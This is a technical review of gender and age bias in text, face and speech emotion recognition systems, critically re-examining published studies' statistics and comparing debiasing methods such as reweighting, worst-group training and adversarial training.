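The results show little sign of a gender effect in any of the six models, although Herbert and colleagues conclude that these three are biased for at least one emotion. If the models were unbiased, 155 valid tests would still produce about eight significant results by chance. With 26 independent tests per model, an unbiased model would have a 74% chance of at least one. The smallest p-value is about 0.004, far above the 0.0003 that a correction for 155 tests requires.

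They don't rule one out either, because the chi-square test treats the two versions of a description as if they were unrelated texts. Suppose a model labels 100 of the 1,000 women "sad" and 80 of the men:

| | Man version "sad" | Man version not "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman version "sad"** | 75 | 25 |
| **Woman version not "sad"** | 5 | 895 |

The chi-square test compares 100 with 80 and gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the difference looks like chance. McNemar's test uses only the 30 descriptions for which the label changed. Only the woman was labelled "sad" in 25 of them, and only the man in 5. If gender made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about 0.03% of the time. The paired test is more sensitive because it compares two versions of the same scene, so variation in how sad the scenes are doesn't obscure the effect of gender.

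The published p-values suggest that the unpaired test was too conservative. About two thirds of them are above 0.5, whereas about half should be if the test is valid and there is no bias. A correction for small counts may also have contributed to this excess.

Even the unpaired test would have caught a large effect on a common label. For example, it would probably have detected a gap of four percentage points for an emotion that a model assigns to about 10% of descriptions. For rare labels, it could have missed a gap that was large relative to the label's frequency. Reporting the share of descriptions whose labels changed would be useful here too. All six models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

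### Language models playing a man or a woman

In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) found much larger gender effects with a different kind of prompt. They told five models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, to take on the role of a man or a woman. They then described an event, such as a serious argument with someone dear, and asked for the main emotion the model would feel in that role. The 7,586 events came from ISEAR, an international survey in which people described situations that had made them feel a particular emotion.

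In total, the models produced "anger" 13,173 times in men's roles and 7,042 times in women's roles. They produced "sadness" 6,886 times for men and 10,635 times for women. The largest Llama model produced "anger" five times as often in a man's role as in a woman's. Mistral had the smallest differences, followed by GPT-4.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues then limited one Llama model to the survey's seven emotions and compared its answers with the emotions respondents had reported. In a man's role, the model labeled 93% of the events that had made people angry as "anger", but only 51% of its "anger" labels were correct. It therefore used the label about 1.8 times as often as respondents had reported anger (0.93 / 0.51). In a woman's role, it labeled 49% of these events as "anger", and 81% of its "anger" labels were correct, so it used the label about 0.6 times as often as respondents had reported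 anger. For sadness, the ratios were 1.0 in a man's role and 2.1 in a woman's.

They conclude that the models reflect stereotypes rather than women's and men's real experiences. The survey supports only part of this conclusion. Respondents gave examples of each emotion on request, so the survey can't show whether men get angry more often in everyday life. It does show that the model made stereotyped mistakes about events where the respondent's emotion was known.

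The prompts probably explain much of the contrast with Herbert's results. Some of the role prompts told the model to stay in strict accordance with its identity, which made gender the most prominent information in the prompt. The model also had to pick a single emotion. If anger and sadness are almost equally likely after an argument, a small change in their probabilities can switch the answer, whereas a model allowed to pick several emotions can list both. The studies also used different generations of models and different events.

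Newer models also describe emotions differently when given an age role. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models to play people of different ages and describe their emotional response to images. In the role of an older person, all 17 used fewer words that express excitement. Their descriptions also became longer and referred more often to memories and to the speaker's age.

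Products rarely ask a language model to role-play as a woman, but some might include details about a message's writer in the prompt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 729 social media posts whose writers had labelled their own emotions. Adding the writer's age, gender and race to the prompt changed the models' accuracy slightly, but the median F1 stayed at 0.4. An audit should use the same prompt as the product, including any profile information, because results from a role-playing prompt may not carry over.

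### Whose emotions do text systems miss?

A system can pass a word-swap test and still misread one gender more often. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, looked for such a gap in posts from TalkLife, a social media platform for sharing feelings. Users tag their posts with a mood and can state their gender, so the researchers did not need annotators to label the emotions and did not have to estimate gender.

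The researchers selected 16 mood tags, such as "lonely", "furious" and "excited", and grouped them into five emotions and then into positive and negative. This left 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 women and men. They ran 18 models on them:

- Six classifiers trained on labelled texts.
- Three methods based on word lists.
- Nine language models with openly available weights.

With 16 tags, five emotions and two sentiments, there are 18 × 23 = 414 combinations of model and class.

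The study counts two kinds of error. A valence error is a positive label for a post its author tagged as negative, or the reverse. A salience error is a neutral label for a post with an emotional tag. Confusing anger with fear does not count as an error, because both are negative.

Men's posts had higher error rates for every type of model and for both positive and negative emotions. For the classifiers and word lists, Smirnov and colleagues had published their analysis plan in advance. In these 207 combinations, valence errors were significantly more common for men in 176:

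| Level of analysis | Combinations | Significantly more errors for men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 18 | 18 |
| Emotion | 45 | 43 |
| Mood tag | 144 | 115 |

Error rates for women were not significantly higher in any combination. All nine language models also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts, but Smirnov and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory because it was not in the plan.

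The results are impressively consistent, but the 414 combinations are not independent, because each post counts once under its tag, once under its emotion and once under its sentiment. The significance test also treats posts as independent, although the average author wrote about 12 of them. If the analysis resampled authors, some of the 115 significant results for single tags might lose significance, but the overall direction would be unlikely to reverse.

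Differences in base rates can't explain the result, because the gap remains within most single tags.

However, the study measures only half of what equalised odds requires. Every post had an emotional tag, so the study can't show how often the models detect emotion in posts by people who feel nothing in particular. A model that tends to find emotion in women's posts would miss fewer of their feelings but raise more false alarms. The results are therefore more relevant to a service that looks for people in distress than to a tool that flags angry customers.

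### Why men's posts produce more errors

The models made more mistakes on men's posts than on women's, whether the posts were positive or negative, so they seem to be worse at telling men's positive and negative feelings apart. Rating men's posts as more negative than women's would not explain this pattern, because it would lead to more mistakes on men's positive posts but fewer on their negative ones.

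Smirnov and colleagues suspected that human annotators misread men and that models learn this from their labels. They tested the first suspicion on enISEAR, a collection of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events by writers of known gender. Each writer had been given an emotion to write about, and five annotators per text guessed it after the emotion word was removed. Their labels were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's texts and 23.6% for women's.

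The p-value of 0.001 for this gap assumes that all 5,005 labels are independent, but each text has five labels. With one majority label per text, the error rates are 23.4% and 18.2%, and the p-value is 0.047. This is moderate evidence that people have the same problem as the models.

A model that reproduced these majority labels perfectly would show no gender gap when tested against them, even though it would misread men's texts 5.2 points more often than women's.

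Annotators' mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because methods based on word lists are also less accurate on men's texts. People helped to build these lists, but they judged words rather than posts by women and men, so a habit of misreading men's posts could not have affected the lists in the same way. A simpler explanation is that men's texts contain fewer or less familiar clues to the writers' feelings, which would make both people and models less accurate. Smirnov and colleagues cite research in which women were more emotionally expressive and men had more difficulty describing their feelings.

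Men might also choose mood tags less carefully than women, or more often as a joke. Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of posts by each gender, but 5% of men's tags, and none of women's, are the opposite of what the writer feels. The model's measured error for men would be 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23%, which is 3 points higher than for women even though the model is equally accurate for both. The gap in enISEAR counts somewhat against this explanation, since its writers were given an emotion to write about.

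Annotators who resemble the author of a text may be a little better at recognizing the author's emotions. In the study by Li and colleagues, annotators of the author's own age group, gender and race reached a macro F1 of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for annotators who differed in at least two of these. Language models scored 0.40. The study had too few people to determine which of the three characteristics mattered, so it isn't evidence that male annotators would narrow the gap for men.

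### When a gender gap looks like a change in mood

Researchers often use sentiment tools to compare groups or follow a population's mood over time. If a tool misses more of men's emotions than women's, a change in the share of men can look like a change in mood. Smirnov and colleagues calculate how large this effect can be.

Suppose the same share f of women and men express sadness. A tool misses a share e of women's sad posts and a share e + Δ of men's. It then detects sadness in f × (1 − e) of the women's posts and f × (1 − e − Δ) of the men's. Dividing the first by the second and subtracting 1 gives what they call the bias attribution factor:

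k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

The true share f cancels out. If the tool misses 30% of women's sad posts and 35% of men's, k is 0.70 / 0.65 − 1 = 7.7%. A group of women would appear 7.7% sadder than an equally sad group of men.

In the TalkLife data, k exceeded 10% for 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag, and peaked at about 50%. The average k across models was highest for "excited" (24%), "furious" (17%) and "lonely" (16%), and lowest for "angry" (5%), "frustrated" (4%) and "annoyed" (4%). With a k of 24%, a tool that missed 30% of women's excited posts would miss about 43% of men's.

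These numbers are large compared with the effects researchers report. Smirnov and colleagues mention, for example, a 20% rise in anxiety on social media after the election of a Spanish prime minister and a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

Most real comparisons would be distorted less, because the formula compares an all-women group with an all-men group. If the share of men falls from 70% to 30%, the tool in the example detects 68.5% of sad posts instead of 66.5%, which looks like a 3% increase in sadness.

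The formula also leaves out false alarms. If 20% of posts are sad and the tool wrongly labels 10% of the others as sad for both genders, it labels 22% of women's posts and 21% of men's as sad. The apparent difference is 4.8% instead of 7.7%, and it would be larger if false alarms were more common for women. Researchers who know each poster's gender can avoid the problem in studies of change over time by following women and men separately.

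### No comparable test by authors' age

No large study seems to have compared emotion recognition errors by writers' age using labels from the writers themselves. Li and colleagues recorded ages, but had only 123 writers, all under 60, and too few in each age group to analyze separately.

The closest evidence comes from *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2023), in which Aguirre and Dredze trained a model to predict whether Trustpilot customer reviews were positive, neutral or negative. The correct answers came from the reviewers' star ratings, so no annotator had to interpret the text. The table shows F1 for the standard model, in percent.

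| Reviewers | Under 35 | Over 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Men | 83.1 | 84.6 |

The model did better on younger women than on older women, but slightly better on older men than on younger ones. With another training method, it did better on older women (85.7) than on younger women (82.7). These results show no consistent age gap, but the evidence is weak. Little can be inferred about people in their seventies from an "over 45" group, star ratings measure satisfaction rather than emotion, and F1 also depends on how often each group gives good and bad ratings.

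An auditor can't easily fill this gap by estimating writers' ages from their text. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six leading language models three students' handwritten answers to a question about happiness. The students were 17, 28 and 45, and most of the models confidently attributed the 17-year-old's cautious, thoughtful answer to one of the adults.

Three answers are too few to measure an error rate. But if a model estimates higher ages for formal, guarded writing, its errors could create a false age gap, as errors that depend on facial expression can for faces.

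## Reducing the gap with data weights and group information

Developers usually train an emotion recognition system to minimize its average loss, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the label. If 1% of the training examples come from older people, doubling the loss on those examples raises the average by only about 1%. Training therefore does little to correct mistakes about older people.

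A developer can reduce the gap by adding examples from the group the system serves worst, changing how much each example counts in training, or building age or gender into what the model learns. Nearly all of these methods need group labels only during training. The exception is a model that takes age as an input, because the product then needs each user's actual or estimated age.

### How imbalanced data creates a gap

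A group can be rare in the whole training set, or only among the examples of one emotion. In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared these two kinds of imbalance for gender. They built 88 training sets of about 117,000 AffectNet images each and trained the same type of network on every set.

Removing all women from the training data had a surprisingly small effect. Averaged over the emotions, the true-positive rate was 6 points lower for women than for men, although the gap for anger was 24 points. Removing all men instead made the average rate 7 points lower for men than for women. Removing only the angry women, with all other emotions balanced, widened the gap for anger to 44 points. Removing only the neutral faces of one gender produced a gap of 69 or 76 points for neutral faces, depending on the gender removed.

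A network trained only on men's faces can't use gender as a clue to emotion, and most of what it learns also works for women's faces. But if the training set includes both men and women, and all the angry faces are men's, looking like a woman becomes a reliable sign that a face isn't angry.

*Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2022) reported more reassuring results from an earlier experiment, which used training sets of about 9,500 images from FER+, a relabelled version of Fer2013. There was no clear effect as long as women made up 44% to 56% of the angry faces, or 38% to 63% of the happy ones. In FER+ itself, women make up 36% of the angry faces and 61% of the happy ones, so only happiness is within the safe range. The 2024 experiment used twelve times as many images and found no safe range. Small gaps may have been hard to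 see in 2022, because the measured gap typically varied by 3 to 5 points from one training run to the next.

Real datasets are less imbalanced than the most extreme of these training sets. In the four web datasets described earlier, men's images are 2.9 times as likely as women's to have the label "anger". At that ratio, women would make up 26% of the angry faces in a set with equal numbers of women and men. If the gap changes evenly between the two extremes of the 2024 experiment, it would be about 20 points at that share. Hosseini and colleagues trained seven models on those datasets, and each model's largest gap for any emotion was between 10 and 15 points, so the experiment seems to overestimate real gaps somewhat.

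### Collecting, altering and generating examples

The most direct fix is to collect more examples from the group that the system misclassifies. Wang's experiment with retrained last layers suggests that data from a few people can be enough in a narrow setting. Training the last layer on 36 older people instead of 36 young people improved accuracy on older faces, and training it on 18 of each achieved 76% to 94% of that improvement. For POSTER++ trained on RAF-DB, accuracy on older faces was 84.7% with the mixed group, compared with 73.7% with young people only.

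Training only on older people closed the gap partly by making the models worse for young people. Judging by the published figures, NLA's accuracy on young faces fell from 94.2% to at most 87.3%. To use such a system outside that one studio, a developer would probably need faces recorded in the new setting.

Data augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing images, for example by rotating or blurring them, needs fewer resources. In *Mitigating Aging Bias in Facial Expression Recognition through Subgroup-Aware Data Augmentation*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2026) used stronger alterations for people aged 65 and over than for everyone else. They report substantial improvements for older people, but their test set had no older faces for five of the seven emotions and very few for the other two. They also trained the new model on different, better balanced images than the baseline, so the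 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the alterations.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues mainly changed the mix of ages. When they increased the share of images showing people aged 65 to 84 from 6% to 23%, accuracy for that group rose from 61.5% to 63.0%, which is within the range of chance. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.4 points for the three younger groups. For people aged 85 and over, it rose from 64.9% to 69.3%, and its standard deviation across five test runs dropped from 14 points to 2.5. A larger test set explains this drop just as well as more stable learning, which is the researchers' explanation. The unbalanced test set had about nine people of this age per run and the balanced one about 195, so chance alone would produce standard deviations of about 16 and 3 points.

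In *SynPAIN*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) used image generators to create 5,355 synthetic people for less than $800, each with a neutral face and an expressive one. They added the 2,895 synthetic people aged 75 to 93 to about 226,000 real images and trained a pain detector, which is closely related to an emotion recognition system. On real recordings of older adults, average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs, rose from 0.345 to 0.369. The AUC barely changed overall (0.775 to 0.778), and it fell from 0.787 to 0.778 for people with dementia.

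That test included only older people, so it can't show whether the gap between them and younger people narrowed. Taati and colleagues also didn't try adding younger synthetic faces, which might have helped just as much.

Generated faces can bring new problems. Within each ethnic group, 2.0% to 5.7% of the pairs of generated women looked very similar to each other, compared with 0.3% to 1.9% of the pairs of men. Adding more images of a group also doesn't necessarily improve results for that group. When tested on older synthetic faces, a detector trained only on other older synthetic faces had an AUC of 0.643, while one trained only on younger faces reached 0.695. In an earlier study, copying real expressions of pain onto synthetic faces did not improve the detector, perhaps because it added new faces but no new expressions.

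### Resampling and reweighting

Developers can also balance the data they already have. Resampling usually means dropping examples from the larger groups. The 2022 experiment on FER+ used a rule that equalises the genders without changing how common each emotion is:

share kept = smallest share of either gender in any emotion / this gender's share in this emotion

The smallest share in FER+ is women's share of the angry faces, at 36.3%. The rule therefore keeps all the angry women's faces, 57% of the angry men's (36.3 / 63.7) and about 73% of all images.

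Reweighting keeps every example but makes some count more than others. Gaya-Morey and colleagues multiply the loss of each image by

weight = number of images in the smallest cell / number of images in this image's cell

where a cell is one expression in one age group. If the smallest cell has 40 images, each of those gets a weight of 1, and each image in a cell of 80,000 gets 0.0005. The weights in every cell add up to 40, so all cells have the same influence on training.

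The drawback is that a few images now matter a lot. Suppose a training set has 100 older and 10,000 younger faces. A standard formula for weighted averages, (Σw)² / Σw², gives the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative:

(100 × 1 + 10,000 × 0.01)² / (100 × 1² + 10,000 × 0.01²) = 396

Dropping younger faces until the groups were equal would leave only 200 images. Reweighting is therefore better than resampling here, but it still leaves much of the information in the 10,100 images unused. A network has a similar problem to a simple average. It can memorise the 100 older faces instead of learning what they have in common, and one wrong label among them does as much damage as 100 wrong labels among the younger ones.

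Both methods also depend on correct group labels. When Gao and colleagues tested DeepFace on a standard dataset, its age estimates for people in their seventies were off by 27 years on average and nearly always too low. A developer using such estimates would give many older people the low weight meant for the middle-aged. Gaya-Morey and colleagues used MiVOLO, which is off by about 5 years on common test sets.

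### Teaching the model about age

Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared age weights with two other methods. The first adds an output layer that predicts the person's age, and training minimises a weighted sum of the expression loss and the squared error in age. To predict age, the network has to learn features such as wrinkles, which may help it distinguish them from expressions. The second method gives the last layer the person's age as a number, along with the features it already uses to choose an expression.

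The table shows macro F1 on the same posed photographs as in their audit of the unrepaired networks.

| Network | Repair | Under 18 | 18 to 59 | 60 and over | Gap, adults to older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | None | 0.778 | 0.831 | 0.733 | 0.098 |
| | Age weights | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.762 | 0.042 |
| | Second task | 0.764 | 0.809 | 0.780 | 0.030 |
| | Age as input | 0.756 | 0.812 | 0.786 | 0.025 |
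| Swin Transformer | None | 0.744 | 0.826 | 0.754 | 0.073 |
| | Age weights | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.037 |
| | Second task | 0.781 | 0.836 | 0.751 | 0.085 |
| | Age as input | 0.736 | 0.823 | 0.782 | 0.040 |
| ConvNeXt | None | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.753 | 0.092 |
| | Age weights | 0.770 | 0.852 | 0.814 | 0.038 |
| | Second task | 0.786 | 0.840 | 0.794 | 0.047 |
| | Age as input | 0.785 | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.048 |

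Age weights worked best for ConvNeXt. They raised its score for older people by 6 points and cut the gap between them and adults by more than half, while children's score fell by about 1 point. Most of the improvement came from neutral faces, which the network mistook less often for angry or sad ones. It became slightly worse at recognising older people's fear, disgust and anger.

The age gap can shrink by more than older people gain if results for younger people get worse. With age weights, MobileNetV3's gap shrank by 5.6 points, but nearly half of that came from a 2.7-point drop for adults under 60.

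The second task and the age input probably help less than the table suggests, because Gaya-Morey and colleagues combined each with age weights. Compared with age weights alone, adding the second task lowered the score for older people by 2 points in ConvNeXt and 5 points in the Swin Transformer, which then did no better for older people than it had without any repair. Adding the age input lowered their score by about 2 points in both networks. Only MobileNetV3, by far the smallest of the three networks, benefited from the additional age information.

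On average across the nine repaired versions, the score for older people rose by 3.9 points, and the scores for adults and children fell by 0.5 and 0.2 points. The 3.9-point average is a better guide to what a developer can expect than ConvNeXt's 6-point gain, which is the best of nine results on the same 57 older people in FACES.

The second task needs ages only during training, while a product with an age input also needs them whenever it is used. An error in the age can then bring the bias back. If an age estimator puts a 75-year-old at 48, the network will interpret the wrinkles as it would on a middle-aged face.

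### A benchmark for speech

In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues compared 13 methods for reducing gender gaps in speech emotion recognition. They trained small classifiers on two fixed encoders, WavLM and XLSR, using clips from the MSP-Podcast and CREMA-D datasets. For each emotion, they varied the gender ratio of the training clips from 1:1 to 1:40, with the larger share going to the gender that was already more common. In MSP-Podcast, for instance, most angry clips came from men and most sad ones from women. They did not change the gender mix of the test clips.

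Without mitigation, the true-positive gap (a root mean square over emotions) grew steadily as the imbalance increased from 1:1 to 1:40, rising from 0.08 to 0.21 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.10 to 0.31 on CREMA-D. Macro F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on CREMA-D but hardly changed on MSP-Podcast.

The next table shows the results for WavLM at a ratio of 1:20. It leaves out two adversarial methods, which try to remove gender from what the model learns.

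| Repair | Needs gender labels | MSP-Podcast F1 | MSP-Podcast gap | CREMA-D F1 | CREMA-D gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Downsampling | Yes | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Reweighting | Yes | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Worst group (GDRO) | Yes | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Worst group, adjusted for size (GADRO) | Yes | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Gap penalty | Yes | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
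| BLIND, with gender | Yes | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| BLIND, without gender | No | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| LfF | No | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| SiH | No | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| DisEnt | No | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| LVR | No | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

Downsampling and reweighting reduced the gap most. Reweighting multiplies each clip's loss by the number of clips with the same emotion, divided by the number of those clips with speakers of the same gender. At a gender ratio of 1:20, a clip from the rarer gender gets a weight of 21 and one from the other gender gets 1.05.

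The paper concludes that reweighting reduces F1 only minimally. That is true on CREMA-D, but on MSP-Podcast F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.37 with WavLM and from 0.41 to 0.36 with XLSR, a loss of about an eighth. Accuracy does not show this loss, since it rose from 0.72 to 0.75 with both encoders. It counts every yes-or-no decision about every emotion, and most of the right answers are "no", so a model can gain accuracy by detecting rare emotions less often, which would also narrow the gap. Separate true-positive rates for women and men would show how much of the narrowing came from missed detections.

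**Worst-group training** minimises the higher of the two genders' losses instead of the average:

loss = max(loss for women, loss for men)

This had no effect on the true-positive gap on MSP-Podcast with WavLM, and only reduced it from 0.18 to 0.16 with XLSR. This is probably because women were rare among the angry clips but common among the sad ones, so the average loss for women could be low even if the model missed most of their anger. A separate group for every combination of gender and emotion would solve this, but one such group, fearful men, had only ten training clips.

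The adjusted version adds λ/√n to each gender's loss, where n is the number of clips from that gender and λ is a constant. In one of the CREMA-D training sets, with 357 clips from women and 1,419 from men, λ = 4 adds 0.21 to women's loss and 0.11 to men's. This helps because a network can memorise a small group's clips, which makes that group's training loss misleadingly low. On MSP-Podcast, the adjustment narrowed the gap a little with both WavLM and XLSR. With XLSR, the gap fell from 0.18 to 0.14 and F1 did not fall.

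**The gap penalty** adds the gaps themselves to the loss:

loss = emotion loss + 4 × (true-positive gap + false-positive gap)

This penalty is the most direct way to pursue equalised odds, but it achieved little with WavLM. With XLSR it narrowed the gaps by about 3 points but lowered F1 by 3 to 4 points. The penalty may fail because the network learns from batches of only 32 clips. At most ten of the roughly 900 batches in the MSP-Podcast training set contain a fearful man, so if the program computes the gap within each batch, the others provide no information about the gap for fear.

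**BLIND** trains a second model to predict the speaker's gender and gives less weight to clips where the prediction is easy. On CREMA-D with XLSR, it increased the gap from 0.25 to 0.52 and reduced F1 from 0.68 to 0.46.

The methods without gender labels look for signs that a model is relying on a shortcut. LfF trains a second model that favours easy patterns, and gives each clip the weight

weight = second model's loss / (second model's loss + main model's loss)

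If the second model has learned to associate angry voices with men, it does badly on clips of angry women. If its loss on such a clip is 2.0 and the main model's loss is 0.5, the clip gets a weight of 0.8. SiH works similarly, and DisEnt also mixes features from different clips to break the link between gender and emotion. The other version of BLIND gives less weight to clips that the main model is likely to get right. LVR pulls clips with the same emotion closer together in the encoder's output.

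With WavLM, none of these five methods brought the gap on MSP-Podcast below 0.18, while reweighting brought it to 0.08. The paper recommends LVR for developers without gender labels, but with XLSR it widened the MSP-Podcast gap from 0.18 to 0.25. LfF was more consistent, though its improvements were small. An easy pattern doesn't have to be related to gender, so much of what these methods correct may be other shortcuts.

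### Guessing the groups

If a dataset has no gender labels, a developer can also estimate them and then use an ordinary repair. Lin, Chou and Lee (2025) tested this on CREMA-D at a ratio of 1:20 in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*. They compared repairs that used true gender, gender estimated by a model that was right for 94.4% of clips, and 16 clusters of similar voices found without labels. The table shows the true-positive gap between women and men, with macro F1 in brackets. Without a repair, the gap was 0.278 and F1 was 0.651.

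| Repair | True gender | Estimated gender | Voice clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 0.094 (0.598) | 0.137 (0.580) | 0.201 (0.561) |
| Reweighting | 0.171 (0.646) | 0.197 (0.647) | 0.237 (0.642) |
| GDRO | 0.199 (0.627) | 0.229 (0.632) | 0.228 (0.639) |
| GADRO | 0.185 (0.621) | 0.229 (0.631) | 0.223 (0.638) |

On average, using estimated gender reduced the gap about 70% as much as using true gender did, and using voice clusters reduced it about half as much. This is a better result than any of the five label-free methods in *EMO-Debias* achieved on MSP-Podcast, and it requires only a publicly available model.

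An error rate of 5.6% removes almost a third of the benefit because mislabeled clips make up a large share of the rare combinations of gender and emotion. One of the training sets had 1,080 neutral clips from men and 54 from women. If the estimator is wrong equally often for both, it labels about 60 of the men's clips as women's and 51 of the women's clips correctly. More than half of the clips that get a high weight as women's are then from men.

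Clusters could in principle also help groups that nobody has labelled. On CREMA-D, Lin and colleagues found that using 16 clusters reduced the true-positive gap between three age groups from 0.153 to between 0.122 and 0.140. But the gap in label frequencies did not improve on average, and F1 fell by about 5%. CREMA-D has only 91 actors, so this is weak evidence that clusters reduce age gaps.

### Where the cost in accuracy comes from

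Most of the accuracy lost in these experiments seems to come from having too little data rather than from equality itself. Downsampling at 1:20 throws away more than 90% of the clips. On one CREMA-D training set, it left only 166 of 1,776, including two sad clips from men. F1 still fell by only 5 points, which suggests that the pretrained encoder had already learned most of what the task requires.

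The balanced training sets in *EMO-Debias* give a rough idea of why reweighting lowers F1. On MSP-Podcast, a model trained with a 1:1 gender ratio had the same gap as the reweighted model (0.08) but an F1 of 0.41 instead of 0.37. The model trained at 1:20 without reweighting scored 0.43. At most 2 of the 6 points lost with reweighting can therefore come from narrowing the gap, and the other 4 probably reflect the shortage of clips from the rarer gender. This assumes that the balanced training set wasn't much larger than the unbalanced one.

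A gap of about 0.10 may be the lowest that can be measured on CREMA-D. One of its test sets has only seven clips of men in which most listeners heard sadness. If only the dominant emotion in each clip is counted, a model that detected 80% of cases in both genders would show a gap of about 0.11 by chance.

If one group is inherently harder to read, equalising error rates must reduce accuracy for the other. Suppose the best possible system could recognise 90% of younger faces and 80% of older ones. Equal error rates would then lower accuracy for younger people by 10 points without helping anyone. It's unclear whether older faces have such a limit. Human raters were less accurate on the older people in FACES, at 76%, but QCS reached 93.9% on them after Wang retrained its last layer on other older people from the same studio.

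Debiasing can also lower accuracy by removing an association that helps the model predict emotions. *EMO-Debias* skewed only the training and development data, so a model that had learned to associate anger with men did not benefit from that association on the test data. If men in a real application are angry more often than women, removing the association would make predictions less accurate on average.

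The benchmark probably exaggerates how much repairs can reduce gender gaps in practice. Lin and colleagues justify their ratios by citing speech collections with nine men for every woman, but those collections are imbalanced overall, and that kind of imbalance did little harm in the experiments on faces. The link between gender and a particular emotion is usually weaker than nine to one. For anger in AffectNet, the ratio is 2.6 men to one woman. At a ratio of 1:5, the gaps in *EMO-Debias* were only 0.05 to 0.07 larger than in balanced data, so balancing a typical dataset should reduce the gap by less than that.

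Balancing the data by gender should also discard fewer images than balancing it by age. Equalising the number of women and men within each emotion in AffectNet keeps 83% of the training images. The same approach is impractical for age because only about 1% of the people in the web datasets are over 54. Dropping younger people until both groups were the same size would leave about 2% of the images.

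## Removing age or gender information from the model

A developer can try to build a model that can't distinguish age or gender groups, rather than giving it that information. This can remove bias that comes from stereotypes, but it can't correct errors that occur because an emotion looks or sounds different in different groups. The experiments are also less conclusive than their headline figures make them appear, because several started with gaps between groups so small that there was little to reduce, and the most alarming result may be a calculation error.

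### How adversarial training works

The most common method, adversarial training, uses three connected networks. An encoder turns a face or a recording into a list of numbers, called features. An emotion classifier and a gender classifier then each make a prediction from those features. Training repeats four steps:

1. The encoder computes the features of a clip, and both classifiers make their predictions.
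2. The program adjusts the encoder and the emotion classifier to make the emotion prediction better.
3. It adjusts the gender classifier to make the gender prediction better.
4. It adjusts the encoder to make the gender prediction worse.

The last two steps use the same gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the gender classifier's loss. *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models* (2023) describes the component that makes this possible, a gradient reversal layer. It passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back to the encoder. In effect, the encoder minimises

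loss = emotion loss − λ × gender loss

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. A large λ makes hiding gender more important than recognising emotions.

*Elucidate Gender Fairness in Singing Voice Transcription* (2023) points out that this approach enforces independence between the features and gender. An emotion classifier that uses only such features assigns each label to women and men at the same rate, which is demographic parity. This doesn't guarantee equal error rates. If men are angry more often in the training data, any feature that reveals anger also reveals something about gender, so the encoder has to remove some of the information about anger.

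A developer who is aiming for equalised odds instead can also give the gender classifier the true emotion label. The encoder then only has to remove gender information in the model's output that can't be inferred from the true emotion. Gorrostieta and colleagues tried this in their model of arousal in speech and compared it with a penalty on gaps in true-positive rates. Negative gaps in the table mean worse results for women.

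| Repair | Concordance (CCC) | CCC gap | True-positive gap, summed over high and low arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.684 | −0.234 | −0.067 |
| Adversarial | 0.518 | 0.072 | 0.038 |
| Gap penalty | 0.661 | −0.171 | −0.016 |

Adversarial training narrowed both gaps and reversed their direction, but CCC fell by a quarter. Its results also varied widely when only the random seed changed. The penalty reduced accuracy much less. It may have worked better here than the similar penalty in *EMO-Debias* because the batches were larger (200 clips) and there were only two classes, which made the gap within a batch easier to measure.

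Features can still contain gender information even when a gender classifier fails to detect it. *Speaker-invariant Affective Representation Learning via Adversarial Training* (2019) says that gradient reversal often leaves some information about the speaker. According to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, one reason is that the standard method treats every moment of a recording alike, although gender cues may be concentrated in a few moments.

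Gender information can remain in the features after adversarial training. In *Is It Still Fair?*, a classifier correctly identified gender from the features for anger only about 36% of the time after this training, which the paper counts as a success. But guessing would be right about half the time if the test clips are balanced by gender. Reversing the classifier's answers would make it right about 64% of the time, so the features still reveal gender. A better check is to train a new gender classifier on the finished features.

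### Three face models from 2020

In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, Xu, White and colleagues (2020) compared removing group information with using it. They trained three versions of a network on 11,512 images from RAF-DB, labelled for gender, race and age group, and tested them on another 2,876.

The plain model only learned to predict expressions. The attribute-aware model also received the person's gender, race and age group, which it converted into 512 numbers and added to the 512 features before the last layer. Because that layer only computes weighted sums, adding these numbers raises or lowers each expression's score by a fixed amount for each group.

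The disentangled model had extra branches that predicted gender, race and age from the features. To remove this information, Xu and colleagues used a confusion loss, which for a group attribute with n categories is

confusion loss = −(1/n) × Σ log(predicted probability of each category)

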